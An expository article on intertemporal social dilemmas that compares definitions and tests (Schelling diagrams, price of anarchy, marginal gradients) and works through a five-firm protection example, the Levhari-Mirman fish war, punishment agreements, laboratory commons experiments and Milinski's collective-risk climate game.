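# Intertemporal social dilemmas: when private incentives and collective sustainability part

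## What makes a shared resource or risk a social dilemma over time

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by acting in its own interest, but everyone ends up worse off if all members do so. In an intertemporal social dilemma, the private gain is immediate and the loss to the group comes later. In overfishing, the standard example, a boat that lands a large catch this year keeps all the proceeds, but every boat in the fishery shares the smaller stock that follows. Shared risks can create the same problem. A company that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost now, while the lower chance of damage later benefits its competitors as much as itself.

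The collapse of a shared stock, or a failure to pay for protection, is easier to observe than to explain. The owners may have had conflicting interests. They may have planned badly, in a way that would have ruined a sole owner too. Or the protection may have cost more than it was worth, so going without it was reasonable. Only a conflict of interest makes a social dilemma, and distinguishing it from the other two cases requires some definitions and simple arithmetic.

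### Self against group, now against later

Dawes (1980), in *Social dilemmas*, gave an early formal definition of a social dilemma. Each person does best by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. Cooperating means bearing a private cost or showing restraint for the group's benefit, and defecting means declining to do so. Few situations other than the prisoner's dilemma fit this definition. Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), in *The psychology of social dilemmas*, object that it excludes situations where defecting is only sometimes tempting and that it doesn't account for time. Their definition requires only that defection be tempting at times, often for its short-term rewards, and that everyone be worse off, often in the longer term, if everyone defects.

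An intertemporal social dilemma combines two conflicts, one between what is good for a member and what is good for the group, and one between what is good now and what is good later. Either can occur alone. Commuters who drive instead of taking the train jam the roads the same morning, so individual and group interests conflict with almost no delay. A landowner who clear-cuts a private forest and regrets it ten years later faces a conflict between present and future that involves no one else.

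Formal work usually describes the situation as a Markov game. The players share an environment that has a state, such as the size of a fish stock, and their joint actions determine both what each player earns and what the next state will be. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that picks a player's action from what the player observes. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future payoffs count. A payoff one period ahead is multiplied by δ, a payoff two periods ahead by δ², and so on. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sets out this framework for agents that learn by trial and error. Like most of that literature, it uses γ instead of δ.

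Studies of these dilemmas often use two benchmarks, the social planner and the Nash equilibrium. A social planner is an imagined decision maker who chooses everyone's actions to maximise the sum of all payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Economic models of fisheries and climate often use a narrower concept, the Markov perfect equilibrium, in which strategies depend only on the current state. Players then cannot reward or punish each other for past conduct unless the state includes a record of it.

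### An example with five firms

Suppose that n firms face losses next period, and that each can spend 1 now to spare every firm, itself included, a loss of b. In present value the spender gets back δb, so spending pays the firm if δb > 1. The group gets back nδb, so spending pays the group if nδb > 1. The two conditions come apart when

1/(nδ) < b < 1/δ.

With five firms and δ = 0.9, this interval runs from 0.22 to 1.11.

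When b is below 0.22, there is no dilemma, because protection costs more than it returns to the whole group. At b = 0.1, a unit of spending returns only 0.45 to the group, so a planner would also leave the firms unprotected. Between 0.22 and 1.11, spending benefits the group but loses money for the firm that pays. At b = 0.5, a unit returns 2.25 to the group and only 0.45 to the firm that spends it. If all five firms spend, each is 1.25 better off than if none did, but each could gain another 0.55 by stopping while the others continue. Above 1.11, a firm's own return exceeds what it spends, so each firm protects the group by acting in its own interest.

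More firms widen the interval only by reducing its lower end. With fifty firms, it starts at 0.022 and still ends at 1.11. Adding parties therefore turns some cases where protection was worthless into dilemmas, but never cases where self-interest was already enough.

Now suppose that b = 1.5, well above the interval, and that the firms ignore the future. Each sees a cost of 1 and no benefit, so none spends. They behave just as they do in the dilemma at b = 0.5, but here each firm is failing by its own standard. Its stated objective uses δ = 0.9, so spending would bring it a net gain of 0.35 whatever the others do. This is short-sightedness, which means giving later payoffs less weight than one's own objective does. A firm can be short-sighted even if it gives the future some weight. At b = 1.5, it will not spend if it acts as though δ were below 0.67.

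Short-sightedness is different from a real preference for the present. If the firms' objective really had δ = 0.5, the interval for b would run from 0.4 to 2, and b = 1.5 would be a true conflict of interest. Any claim that something is a dilemma therefore depends on a stated δ. One can test whether the division among firms is the cause by imagining a single owner of all five who bears all the losses and weighs the future as the firms actually do. At b = 0.5, an owner with δ = 0.9 spends, so the division explains why the separate firms don't. An owner who ignores the future never spends, however large b is, so in that case the division is not the cause.

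In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) measure how strong a dilemma is by letting each player keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperation is still the better choice for every player. In the example, a firm's gain from spending after this exchange is s(δb − 1) + (1 − s)δb, which simplifies to δb − s. Cooperation is the better choice as long as s is below δb, so at b = 0.5 the level is 0.45, and the firms would have to give away a little over half of what they earn. The level falls to 1/n at the bottom of the interval, where every firm in effect works for the total, and reaches 1 at the top, where no sharing is necessary.

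Dilemmas can also come in degrees within one game. In an example from Willis and colleagues, n players contribute to a fund that multiplies the first part of each contribution by k₁ and anything beyond it by a smaller k₂, then divides the proceeds equally. Players who keep less than k₂/n of their reward contribute everything, while those who keep between k₂/n and k₁/n contribute only the first part. With five players, k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 2, these thresholds are 0.4 and 0.8, so a player who keeps 60% of its reward contributes only the first part.

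### Public goods and commons

The firms face a public goods dilemma, in which an individual makes a sacrifice to provide something that everyone shares. In a commons dilemma, an individual takes a private benefit that depletes something everyone shares. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses this division. Psychologists call public goods dilemmas "social fences" and commons dilemmas "social traps".

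In a single round, contributing to a public good and holding back from a shared resource differ only in how they are described. Suppose each firm can take 1 now, which reduces every firm's payoff next period by b. Restraint benefits the firm if δb > 1 and the group if nδb > 1, as before. Over many rounds the two become different, because a lone contributor still adds to the public good, while others can take whatever a lone abstainer leaves.

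*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in teams of five language models playing two simulated worlds. In OpenCleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river. In OpenHarvest, picked apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. When five different models played together, a single cooperative agent could keep the river clean enough, though this lowered its own score. No single agent could keep the apples in OpenHarvest from running out. One model wrote in its notes that the apples it left unpicked mostly went to others. The evidence is thin because the mixed teams played only three versions of each world, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the models.

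### The formal definition

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the definition behind most simulation work. It starts from one-shot games between two players with four payoffs: R to each if both cooperate, P to each if both defect, T to a player who defects on a cooperator, and S to that cooperator. Such a game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and players have at least one of two reasons to defect: greed, to exploit a cooperator (T > R), or fear, to avoid being exploited (P > S).

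Leibo and colleagues introduced the step of labeling policies, rather than single actions, as cooperative or defecting. In a fishery, for example, a skipper cooperates through how the boat fishes over a season. Leibo and colleagues take a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, compute the long-run payoff of each pairing, and check whether the four payoffs satisfy the social dilemma inequalities. If the payoffs do, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma.

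Hughes and colleagues extended this to any number of players, n, and added the clause about time. Their definition uses a Markov game and two disjoint sets of policies, one for cooperation and one for defection. R_c(ℓ) and R_d(ℓ) are the average payoffs to cooperators and to defectors in a group with ℓ cooperators in total. As printed, the conditions are R_c(n) > R_d(0), R_c(n) > R_c(0), and at least one of fear and greed. Fear means that R_d(i) > R_c(i) for sufficiently small i, and greed means that the same inequality holds for sufficiently large i.

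There is a wrinkle here. R_c(0) is the average payoff to cooperators in a group that has none. And R_d(i) > R_c(i) compares two different players in the same group, when the question is what one player would gain by switching. In the stag hunt, a two-player game whose only temptation is fear, the literal reading at i = 1 sets the defector in a mismatched pair against the cooperator in that pair, and greed appears where there isn't any. What the authors intend is clear from the diagram they draw, which plots R_c(ℓ + 1) against R_d(ℓ). Guo and colleagues also print the R_c(0) condition, but in an appendix they switch to a cleaner notation. C(x) is the payoff to a player who cooperates when x of the *others* cooperate, and D(x) is the payoff to a player who defects in the same company. The full definition then reads:

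- C(n − 1) > D(0): mutual cooperation pays each player more than mutual defection.
- C(n − 1) > C(0): a cooperator does better among cooperators than alone among defectors.
- Fear, greed or both. Fear means D(x) > C(x) when few others cooperate, from x = 0 upwards. Greed means D(x) > C(x) when most others do, up to x = n − 1.
- The dilemma is intertemporal if defection is best in the short run. From a given starting state, and for any policies the others may follow, the policy that earns a player the most over the next k steps is a defecting one whenever k is small enough.

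A plot of C and D against x is a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. For the five firms with δ = 0.9 it contains these numbers, which count each firm's gain over a world where nobody spends:

| Other firms that spend | b = 0.5: spend | b = 0.5: don't | b = 1.5: spend | b = 1.5: don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.55 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 1.70 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 3.05 | 2.70 |
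| 3 | 0.80 | 1.35 | 4.40 | 4.05 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.80 | 5.75 | 5.40 |

At b = 0.5, not spending is better by 0.55 in every row, so both fear and greed are present, even though everyone gets 1.25 if all spend and 0 if none do. At b = 1.5, spending is better by 0.35 in every row, so there is no dilemma. The clause about time holds in both cases, because spending brings only a cost within the first period. Short-run temptation alone is therefore not evidence of a conflict of interest. A diagram is also of little use if it totals payoffs over too short a time. If it counts only the first period, spenders get −1 and the rest get 0 in every row, which makes mutual cooperation look like a mistake.

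Hughes and colleagues dropped one of the 2017 inequalities, 2R > T + S, which ensures that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating. Without it, a game can count as a social dilemma even if universal cooperation isn't the best outcome for the group. This is reasonable because many shared tasks go best when some members work for the group and others don't.

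The definition classifies a game *together with* the chosen policies, so the same game can be classified differently when the policies change. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for the exploiter and 0 for the exploited, and is repeated forever with δ = 0.9. If the cooperative policy is "always cooperate", the long-run payoffs are R = 30, P = 10, T = 40 and S = 0, which is another prisoner's dilemma. If the cooperative policy is instead "cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move", the rules and the players' interests stay the same, but a permanent defector gains only once and then faces defection forever. T therefore falls to 13 and S rises to 9. This removes greed, since T is now less than R, and leaves only slight fear, since P is barely greater than S (10 against 9).

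Applying the definition also requires deciding which policies count as cooperative and which as defecting. Cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree, so Leibo and colleagues measure some behaviour and set two cut-offs. In their apple-gathering game, they measure how often a player fires a beam that removes its rival. Policies that fall between the cut-offs count as neither, and the definition does not cover them.

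### Comparing policies, equilibria and gradients

A Schelling diagram tests for a social dilemma by comparing policies, without requiring an equilibrium. This makes it convenient for simulations too complicated to solve. Researchers can train or instruct some agents to cooperate and others to defect, mix them in different proportions, and record what each earns. The diagram's weakness is that it depends on labels, as just described.

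Another kind of test compares equilibria with the planner's optimum, without labelling any strategy as cooperation or defection. The price of anarchy is the best achievable total payoff divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, say that a Markov game exhibits a social dilemma whenever this ratio exceeds 1. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, apply the same logic to foraging without using the ratio. They place two foragers at a small known reward, with a larger, undiscovered reward some distance away, and let each choose how often to move at random. No rate of exploration counts as cooperative in advance, so a comparison of "all cooperate" with "all defect" would be hard to apply. The best total often comes from one forager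 exploring while the other stays put, but pairs that adjust to each other step by step frequently end up both exploring or both staying. This happens over a wide range of parameter values.

The ratio needs careful reading, though, because it depends on what else is counted in the total. If each of the five firms has an initial wealth of 10, the price of anarchy at b = 0.5 is 56.25/50, or 1.125. If each has 100, it is 1.0125, even though the conflict among the firms is the same size. With no initial wealth, the equilibrium total is zero and the ratio is undefined.

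In large simulations, researchers usually don't find the worst equilibrium but instead use independent learners, agents that each learn by trial and error from their own reward alone and treat the others as part of the environment. These agents are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, therefore concludes that a shortfall equal to the price of anarchy results from decentralised choice, while a larger one points to a failure of learning. The short-sighted firms at b = 1.5 are an example of such a failure. They fall far below the planner's total, even though the only equilibrium there has every firm spending and the true price of anarchy is 1.

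The remaining approach looks at the effect of a small increase in one party's spending on protection. The private marginal gradient is the resulting change in that party's own expected wealth, and the social marginal gradient is the change in everyone's combined wealth. When the social gradient is positive and the private gradient is negative, more protection would benefit the group, but the party that pays for it has no financial reason to provide it. For the firms, the private gradient is δb − 1 and the social gradient is nδb − 1, which equal −0.55 and 1.25 when b = 0.5. Duque and colleagues define both gradients for InvestESG, a simulated economy of companies and investors under climate risk, as the first step in proving when the simulation becomes a social dilemma.

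Gradients are useful because they give thresholds in terms of the parameters, such as the interval for b, but they describe only one point at a time. Suppose protection works only once at least three firms have paid in full. When no firm has paid anything, a small payment by one firm protects no one, so both gradients equal −1. The test therefore detects no conflict, even if all five firms would gain a lot by paying together.

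### Where the tests disagree: the stag hunt

Two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. In the version that Leibo and colleagues use, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Both "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are Nash equilibria.

This game is a serious dilemma by the price of anarchy, since the best total is 8 and the worst equilibrium yields 2, a ratio of 4. It is also a dilemma by the definition of Hughes and colleagues, through fear alone, because D(0) = 1 exceeds C(0) = 0, while D(1) = 3 is less than C(1) = 4. Dawes's definition excludes it, because hunting hares is not the best reply to a partner who hunts the stag. Duque and colleagues use the price of anarchy but also give a definition for one-shot games that excludes this game, because it requires each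 player to gain by leaving mutual cooperation, and here a hunter who leaves loses 1.

When incentives are measured by gradients, whether private and collective incentives conflict depends on how likely the hunters already are to hunt the stag. Suppose each hunter hunts the stag with some probability, and call the partner's probability p. A small increase in a hunter's own probability changes that hunter's expected payoff at the rate 2p − 1 and the pair's total at the rate 1 + 4p, so the total always rises. The hunter's own payoff falls when p is below one half and rises when p is above it, so the hunters face a conflict when they distrust each other but not when they trust each other.

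Whether a game counts as a social dilemma can depend on its exact payoffs. Willis and colleagues require, among other things, that the group's total payoff rise whenever one more player cooperates. The stag hunt above meets this requirement. In Garrido-Merchán's milder version, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a lone stag hunter gets 1. If one hunter switches to the stag while the other hunts hares, the total falls from 6 to 4, so this version does not qualify.

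These verdicts are all correct, but they answer different questions. Usually the most important question is whether the group could keep a good outcome once it got there. The price of stability addresses this directly by putting the *best* equilibrium in the denominator. In the first stag hunt it is 8/8 = 1, so coordination alone could recover the entire loss. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, played once, it is 6/2 = 3, the same as the price of anarchy, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

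## A shared fishery that can be solved exactly

In a fishery, payoffs change from year to year because each catch affects how many fish can be caught later. Most models of this kind are too complicated to solve by hand, but Levhari and Mirman's *The Great Fish War* (1980) presents one that takes only a few lines of algebra to solve. They had international conflicts over fishing rights in mind but warned that real conflicts are wider in scope than their model.

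At the start of each year the sea holds a stock y of fish, and n fishers each take a catch. The fish left behind then grow to (stock left)^θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. An unfished stock settles at 1, so all amounts are fractions of the unfished stock. For example, with θ = 0.5, leaving 0.25 gives a stock of 0.5 next year. Each fisher's yearly utility is the logarithm of their catch, and everyone has the same discount factor δ. The model leaves out fishing costs and fish prices, so the fishers can harm each other only through the stock.

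### What the planner leaves and what rivals leave

The first step is to find what a larger stock is worth. If everyone always takes a fixed fraction of the stock, then 1% more fish this year means a catch about 1% larger this year, θ% larger next year, θ²% larger the year after, and so on. One more unit of log stock therefore adds

1 + θδ + (θδ)² + … = 1/(1 − θδ)

to each fisher's total utility.

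A planner who leaves a fraction m of the stock gives each fisher a catch of (1 − m)y/n. Next year's stock is (my)^θ, and its logarithm contains the term θ log m. The planner discounts that term by δ and values it at 1/(1 − θδ) per unit, so the best m maximises

log(1 − m) + [θδ/(1 − θδ)] log m.

The derivative is zero when m = θδ, so the planner leaves the fraction θδ every year, regardless of the size of the stock or the number of fishers.

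Without a planner, suppose that each of the other n − 1 fishers takes a fraction q of the stock. The remaining fisher can divide what they don't take, which is [1 − (n − 1)q]y, between this year's catch and the sea. This is the planner's trade-off again, with a smaller amount to divide, so the fisher takes the fraction 1 − θδ of it and leaves the fraction θδ. In a symmetric equilibrium this catch must also equal qy, which gives

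q = (1 − θδ)[1 − (n − 1)q], and so q = (1 − θδ)/(n − (n − 1)θδ).

Together the fishers leave 1 − nq, or

θδ/(n − (n − 1)θδ).

This is a Markov perfect equilibrium, since each catch depends only on the current stock. Valcarcel Macua, Zazo and Zazo (2018), in *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games*, reach the same solution for any number of countries by a different method.

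With θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, the planner leaves 47.5% of the stock each year, two rivals leave 31.1% and five leave 15.3%. A stock y that no longer changes satisfies y = (my)^θ, where m is the fraction left. At θ = 0.5 the solution is y = m, so the long-run stocks are 0.475, 0.311 and 0.153. The rivals take a larger share of the stock than the planner but catch less in the long run. The total annual catch is eventually 0.249 under the planner, 0.214 with two rivals and 0.130 with five.

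The rivals fish harder because each has a claim on only part of what it saves. When one of two fishers leaves an extra fish, the other will take 34.4% of whatever that fish adds to next year's stock, so the saver has a claim on only 65.6%. With five fishers, the claim falls to 32.3%. Multiplying the 47.5% that the planner leaves by these two numbers gives exactly the fractions that two and five rivals leave.

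An observer could not identify this conflict from the stock alone. A stock at 31.1% of its unfished level could result from two far-sighted rivals or from one short-sighted owner who acted as though δ were 0.62. Similarly, a sole owner who acted as though δ were 0.31 would leave the same stock as the five rivals. To tell these cases apart, the observer would need to know how the owners weigh the future, or see how one of them manages a fishery of its own.

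### Measuring the loss

When utility is logarithmic, dividing the planner's total utility by the rivals', as in the price of anarchy, does not give a meaningful measure of the damage, because the ratio depends on the unit of catch. Changing the unit adds a constant to every logarithm, which changes the ratio. Suppose two fishers start from an unfished stock of 1,000 tonnes, with θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.95. The ratio is 1.02 if catch is measured in tonnes and 1.01 if it is measured in kilograms. If the unit is the whole unfished stock, every catch is below 1, so every logarithm is negative and the ratio is 0.95, which wrongly suggests that the rivals did better than the planner.

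Equivalent consumption avoids the problem. It asks what constant percentage cut in the planner's catches, every year from now on, would leave each fisher as badly off as the equilibrium does. A change of units has no effect on a percentage cut. For the fish war the answer doesn't depend on the starting stock either. The remaining fraction of the catch is

n/(n − (n − 1)θδ)^(1/(1 − θδ)).

At θ = 0.5 it gives these losses:

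| δ | Planner leaves | Two rivals leave | Loss to each of two | Five rivals leave | Loss to each of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 14.3% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 21.3% |
| 0.95 | 47.5% | 31.1% | 10.5% | 15.3% | 42.1% |
| Close to 1 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 44.4% |

More patience leads the rivals to leave more fish, but it also raises the planner's target, so a gap remains. Even when δ is almost 1, two rivals keep only two thirds of the planner's stock. Patience makes saved fish more valuable, but the others will still take some of them. The loss grows with δ because most of it lies in the future, which patient fishers care about more. The gap would close only if θδ approached 1, but with θ = 0.5 that product can't exceed 0.5.

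Labelling policies as cooperation or defection leads to the same conclusion. Here, cooperating means taking 26.25% of the stock every year, which is each of two fishers' share under the planner, and defecting means taking 34.4%, as in the Markov equilibrium. If payoffs are expressed as equivalent catches, with mutual cooperation set at 100, mutual defection is worth 89.5, exploiting a cooperator 110.5 and being exploited 84.3. This is a prisoner's dilemma by the inequalities of Leibo and colleagues, and the defector's larger catch in the first year is the short-run temptation.

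How far the stock can fall depends on how it grows. Under the growth law (stock left)^θ, a small stock multiplies so fast that it never dies out as long as the fishers leave a fixed fraction. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) also considers a stock that grows by the same percentage at every size. The planner then leaves the fraction δ, and two rivals leave δ/(2 − δ). At δ = 0.95, these fractions are 95% and 90.5%. If the fish left in the sea grow by between 5.3% and 10.5% a year, the planner's stock grows without limit while the rivals' stock shrinks toward zero. (The printed paper has these two limits in reverse order.) The decline is gradual, unlike the abrupt collapse seen with some shared risks.

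### Open access, and Ostrom's reply

The fish war has a fixed number of owners who look ahead, whereas the older view of the commons starts from open access, where anyone may fish and nobody can count on next year's stock. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that share an energy reserve, traces the economic argument to Gordon (1954), in whose fishery competition for the catch uses up the surplus that coordinated use could have preserved. Hardin (1968) made the argument famous as the "tragedy of the commons", using the example of herders on a shared pasture. The fish war approaches open access as the number of owners, n, grows. With fifty owners, θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, only 1.8% of the stock stays in the sea each year.

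Elinor Ostrom replied, in work from 1990 onwards, that depletion is not inevitable. Communities have sustained shared resources for long periods by monitoring each other's use and punishing violations with sanctions that start small and grow. The Markov equilibrium excludes such sanctions.

### Which strategies are allowed

Amir and Nannerup solved the two-fisher game under different assumptions about what each fisher can respond to. Their most surprising result is that when the fishers have the least information, and each must commit at the start to a catch in tonnes for every future year, the equilibrium matches the planner's outcome for every δ. A rival whose catches are fixed won't take more if there are more fish, so a fisher who leaves a fish in the sea keeps its full benefit.

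Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could use this by asking fishers to submit their own catch plans and then holding them to those plans. No fisher could gain by breaking its plan alone. The proposal needs a credible regulator, since without one the fishers would revise their plans whenever the stock differed from what they expected. Anticipating these revisions would bring back the incentive to overfish. The proposal also fails if the fishers affect each other in other ways, such as by pushing down the price, and it is much less appealing if the growth of the stock is uncertain.

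Fishers who can observe past catches can also restrain each other by threatening to punish overfishing. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, studied agreements in which everyone holds back until somebody overfishes, after which all return permanently to the Markov equilibrium. This threat can sustain the planner's catch only if a fisher who overfishes would lose at least as much over the following years as they gain in the first.

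Take two fishers. Under the agreement, each takes (1 − θδ)/2 of the stock. A cheater can divide everything the other doesn't take, which is (1 + θδ)/2 of the stock, and does best by taking the fraction 1 − θδ of it. At θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, this means a catch of 38.7% instead of 26.25%. Counting the smaller stock that follows but not yet the punishment, the cheater's gain in utility is

[log(1 + θδ) − θδ log 2]/(1 − θδ).

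From next year on, the fishers are in the Markov equilibrium. Each year of it costs the cheater

[log(2 − θδ) − (1 − θδ) log 2]/(1 − θδ),

and the discounted sum of these losses is δ/(1 − δ) times as large. The threat works if the sum is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to

δ log(2 − θδ) − δ(1 − θ) log 2 − (1 − δ) log(1 + θδ) ≥ 0.

Amir and Nannerup print this condition with 1 − θδ in the last logarithm, but their earlier steps give 1 + θδ. At θ = 0.5, the left side turns positive at δ ≈ 0.551. With δ = 0.5, a cheater gains 0.066 and loses 0.053, so the agreement fails. With δ = 0.95, the cheater gains 0.113 but loses 2.10, so the agreement holds.

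Just below the threshold, fishers are slightly too impatient to sustain the planner's catch, but they can still sustain one close to it. At δ = 0.5, the planner would leave 25% and the Markov equilibrium leaves 14.3%, while the same threat can sustain an agreement to leave about 23.6%.

This is an instance of the folk theorem, the result that sufficiently patient players can sustain many outcomes better than the one-shot equilibrium if they can respond to past behaviour. Patience makes the punishment effective, although it did nothing to close the gap between the planner and the Markov equilibrium. Letting fishers condition on the past adds equilibria but doesn't remove the Markov one, because a fisher whose rivals ignore history has no reason to use it. At δ = 0.95, the fishery therefore still counts as a dilemma under a test based on the worst equilibrium, but not under one based on the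 best, since two fishers who had reached the planner's catch could keep it.

Whether this fishery is a social dilemma depends on which strategies the fishers can use, which is partly a question of fact. In this model, a fisher can work out the other's catch from next year's stock. If the weather also affected growth, a poor stock could mean either cheating or bad luck, and someone would have to inspect the boats, as in the monitoring Ostrom described. The threat of punishment must also be believable. After one fisher cheats, both would do better to forgive and start again, and if they expect to forgive, the threat no longer deters cheating. Cave therefore also analysed agreements that survive such renegotiation and found that repeated or severe defections limit how much cooperation is possible.

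### Equilibria that spare the fish

Even without memory of past catches, overfishing is not guaranteed. In the solution above, every fisher takes a fixed fraction of the stock, but a Markov strategy can be any rule based on the current stock. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, characterised all Markov perfect equilibria for games of this type and constructed an example in which the fishers use the resource less than the planner would. Fishers could, for instance, hold back while the stock is above some threshold and fish hard once it falls below. The stock then partly reflects past restraint, and if the threshold is high, fishers may catch less than the planner would to avoid crossing it.

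Dutta and Sundaram also proved that payoffs in these equilibria are always below the best achievable, whether the fishers take too much or too little. The size of the stock is a good guide to the loss in the fixed-fraction equilibrium, where the stock shrinks as the number of rivals rises, but a healthy stock alone doesn't show that a commons is well run. Equivalent consumption measures the loss in both cases, because it compares what the fishers get without assuming that they take too much or too little.

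*Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that infinitely many such equilibria exist when the resource is productive enough. In that model, they all eventually lead to overuse, but for any number of years, there is an equilibrium that keeps the stock close to its efficient level for at least that long. With enough players, fishing as hard as possible is also an equilibrium. This matters when computing a price of anarchy, which depends on the worst equilibrium, because the one with a convenient formula may not be the worst.

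### What people do in the laboratory

Theory allows many outcomes, and experiments can show which ones people reach. In *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, Vespa (2020) had participants play a version of the fish war in which strategies that respond to the past could support efficient use. Participants found it hard to cooperate even when the incentives were large. The most common behaviour was consistent with Markov strategies, although these became less popular as the rewards for cooperation rose. Vespa suggests that changing payoffs make it harder to predict what the other player will do. If so, two strangers may never form an agreement even when δ > 0.551, the condition under which one could survive.

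*Continuous versus Discrete Time in Dynamic Common Pool Resource Game Experiments* (Djiguemde, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) compared pairs sharing a renewable resource with sole owners, because the stock alone can't show how a sole owner would have managed it. In Montpellier, 200 students each managed a resource alone, and another 190 shared one in 95 pairs. The model was a groundwater basin, though the instructions described only an abstract resource. Extraction earned money at a declining rate and cost more as the stock fell. The stock started at 15, and the best policy, for one person or for a pair, was to let it rise to 20 and hold it there. Participants played for ten minutes for money, and the final payment included what their last choices would earn if they continued forever. Some could change their extraction every second ("continuous time") and others every ten seconds ("discrete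 time").

The average stock was 17.4 for people on their own and 10.7 for pairs. Only 6 of the 200 individuals ended with a stock below 10, while 48 of the 95 pairs did. Individuals earned about 88% of the maximum. Pairs earned 64% in continuous time and 48% in discrete time.

The drop from 17.4 to 10.7 overstates the conflict somewhat, because a pair has two people drawing on the same inflow. If nobody thought ahead at all, one person would run the stock down to about 5 and a pair would run it down to almost nothing. Some of the difference could thus come from ordinary mistakes with twice the pumping power. It is harder to explain the pairs' behaviour this way once one looks at how they played. Djiguemde and colleagues compared every series of choices with what a planner, a forward-looking rival and a player who ignores the future would have done at the same stock:

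| Best and statistically significant match | Individuals (200) | Pairs (95) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 74 | 3 |
| Forward-looking rival | – | 12 |
| Ignores the future | 5 | 17 |
| None of these | 121 | 63 |

Most play fits no theory well, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but people who ignored the future were rare among individuals and fairly common among pairs. The Markov equilibrium doesn't predict this, because its rivals are as far-sighted as the planner. Sharing a resource seems to have given people a reason to take a larger share and also led some of them to act as if tomorrow's stock didn't matter, perhaps because they expected the other person to take it. Conflict of interest and apparent short-sightedness are therefore harder to separate in the laboratory than in theory.

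Whether time was continuous or discrete made no detectable difference to individuals, but it did to pairs. Of the 17 pairs that ignored the future, 14 played in discrete time. Djiguemde and colleagues think that quick moves let players propose cooperation while giving up less. A player can cut extraction for one second to see if the other follows, which sacrifices a tenth as much as cutting it for a full ten-second period, and can retaliate just as quickly. Choices within pairs were more alike in continuous time, though the experiment couldn't prove that this explanation was correct.

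*A Survey on Dynamic Common Pool Resources* (Djiguemde, 2020) describes an experiment by Herr and colleagues (1997) that isolated the effect of delay. Groups of two and five ordered tokens from a shared pool over ten periods. In one version, each order raised everyone's costs for that period only. In the other, the increases carried over into later periods, as they do when pumping lowers a water table. Orders were close to the Nash equilibrium when costs reset, but more participants ignored the future when costs carried over, and payoffs were lower.

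In the model of *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, private incentives don't conflict with sustainability if the resource regrows fast enough. Self-interested users then preserve it indefinitely, but they deplete it if regrowth is too slow. In the accompanying laboratory test, however, sustaining the resource required both fast regrowth and enough group members willing to follow a costly rule. The experimenters measured this willingness before the game.

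## Paying now to avert a probable collapse

In the fish war, overfishing lowers the stock a little every year. With other shared risks, little changes until the group crosses some threshold, and then everyone suffers a large loss at once. The group has to pay for protection before it knows whether it will need any. Whether this creates a dilemma depends largely on how each member's payment affects the risk.

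### The €120 game

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost their remaining savings with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game. Ten groups played each version.

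If the students split the target equally, each pays €20 and keeps €20 for certain. If the group pays nothing, each student keeps an average of 40(1 − p) euros, where p is the risk of loss. Paying therefore leaves students with more on average only if p is above 50%.

| Risk of loss | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
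| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The ten failures in the bottom row are no evidence of a dilemma, even though they look like a complete breakdown of cooperation. Protection cost more than the loss it was expected to prevent, so a planner who cared only about expected earnings would also have left the target unmet.

At a 90% risk of loss, the group gains a lot by paying, and so does each member if the others pay. A student who withholds a €20 share makes the group miss the target and then expects to keep at most €4. Everyone paying €20 is therefore a Nash equilibrium. So is everyone paying nothing, because one student with €40 can't raise €120 alone. This is a coordination game like the stag hunt, with a price of anarchy of 20/4 = 5 and a price of stability of 1. Members of the five groups that failed needed more confidence that the others would pay, rather than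 a new incentive.

The 50% version is exactly on the boundary. A student whose payment decides the outcome would pay at most 40p euros to save the rest, which is €20 here. Six such students can raise €120 only by splitting it equally, and even then they do no better on average than by paying nothing. Students who dislike risk would have some reason to pay, but very little room to make up for anyone who paid less.

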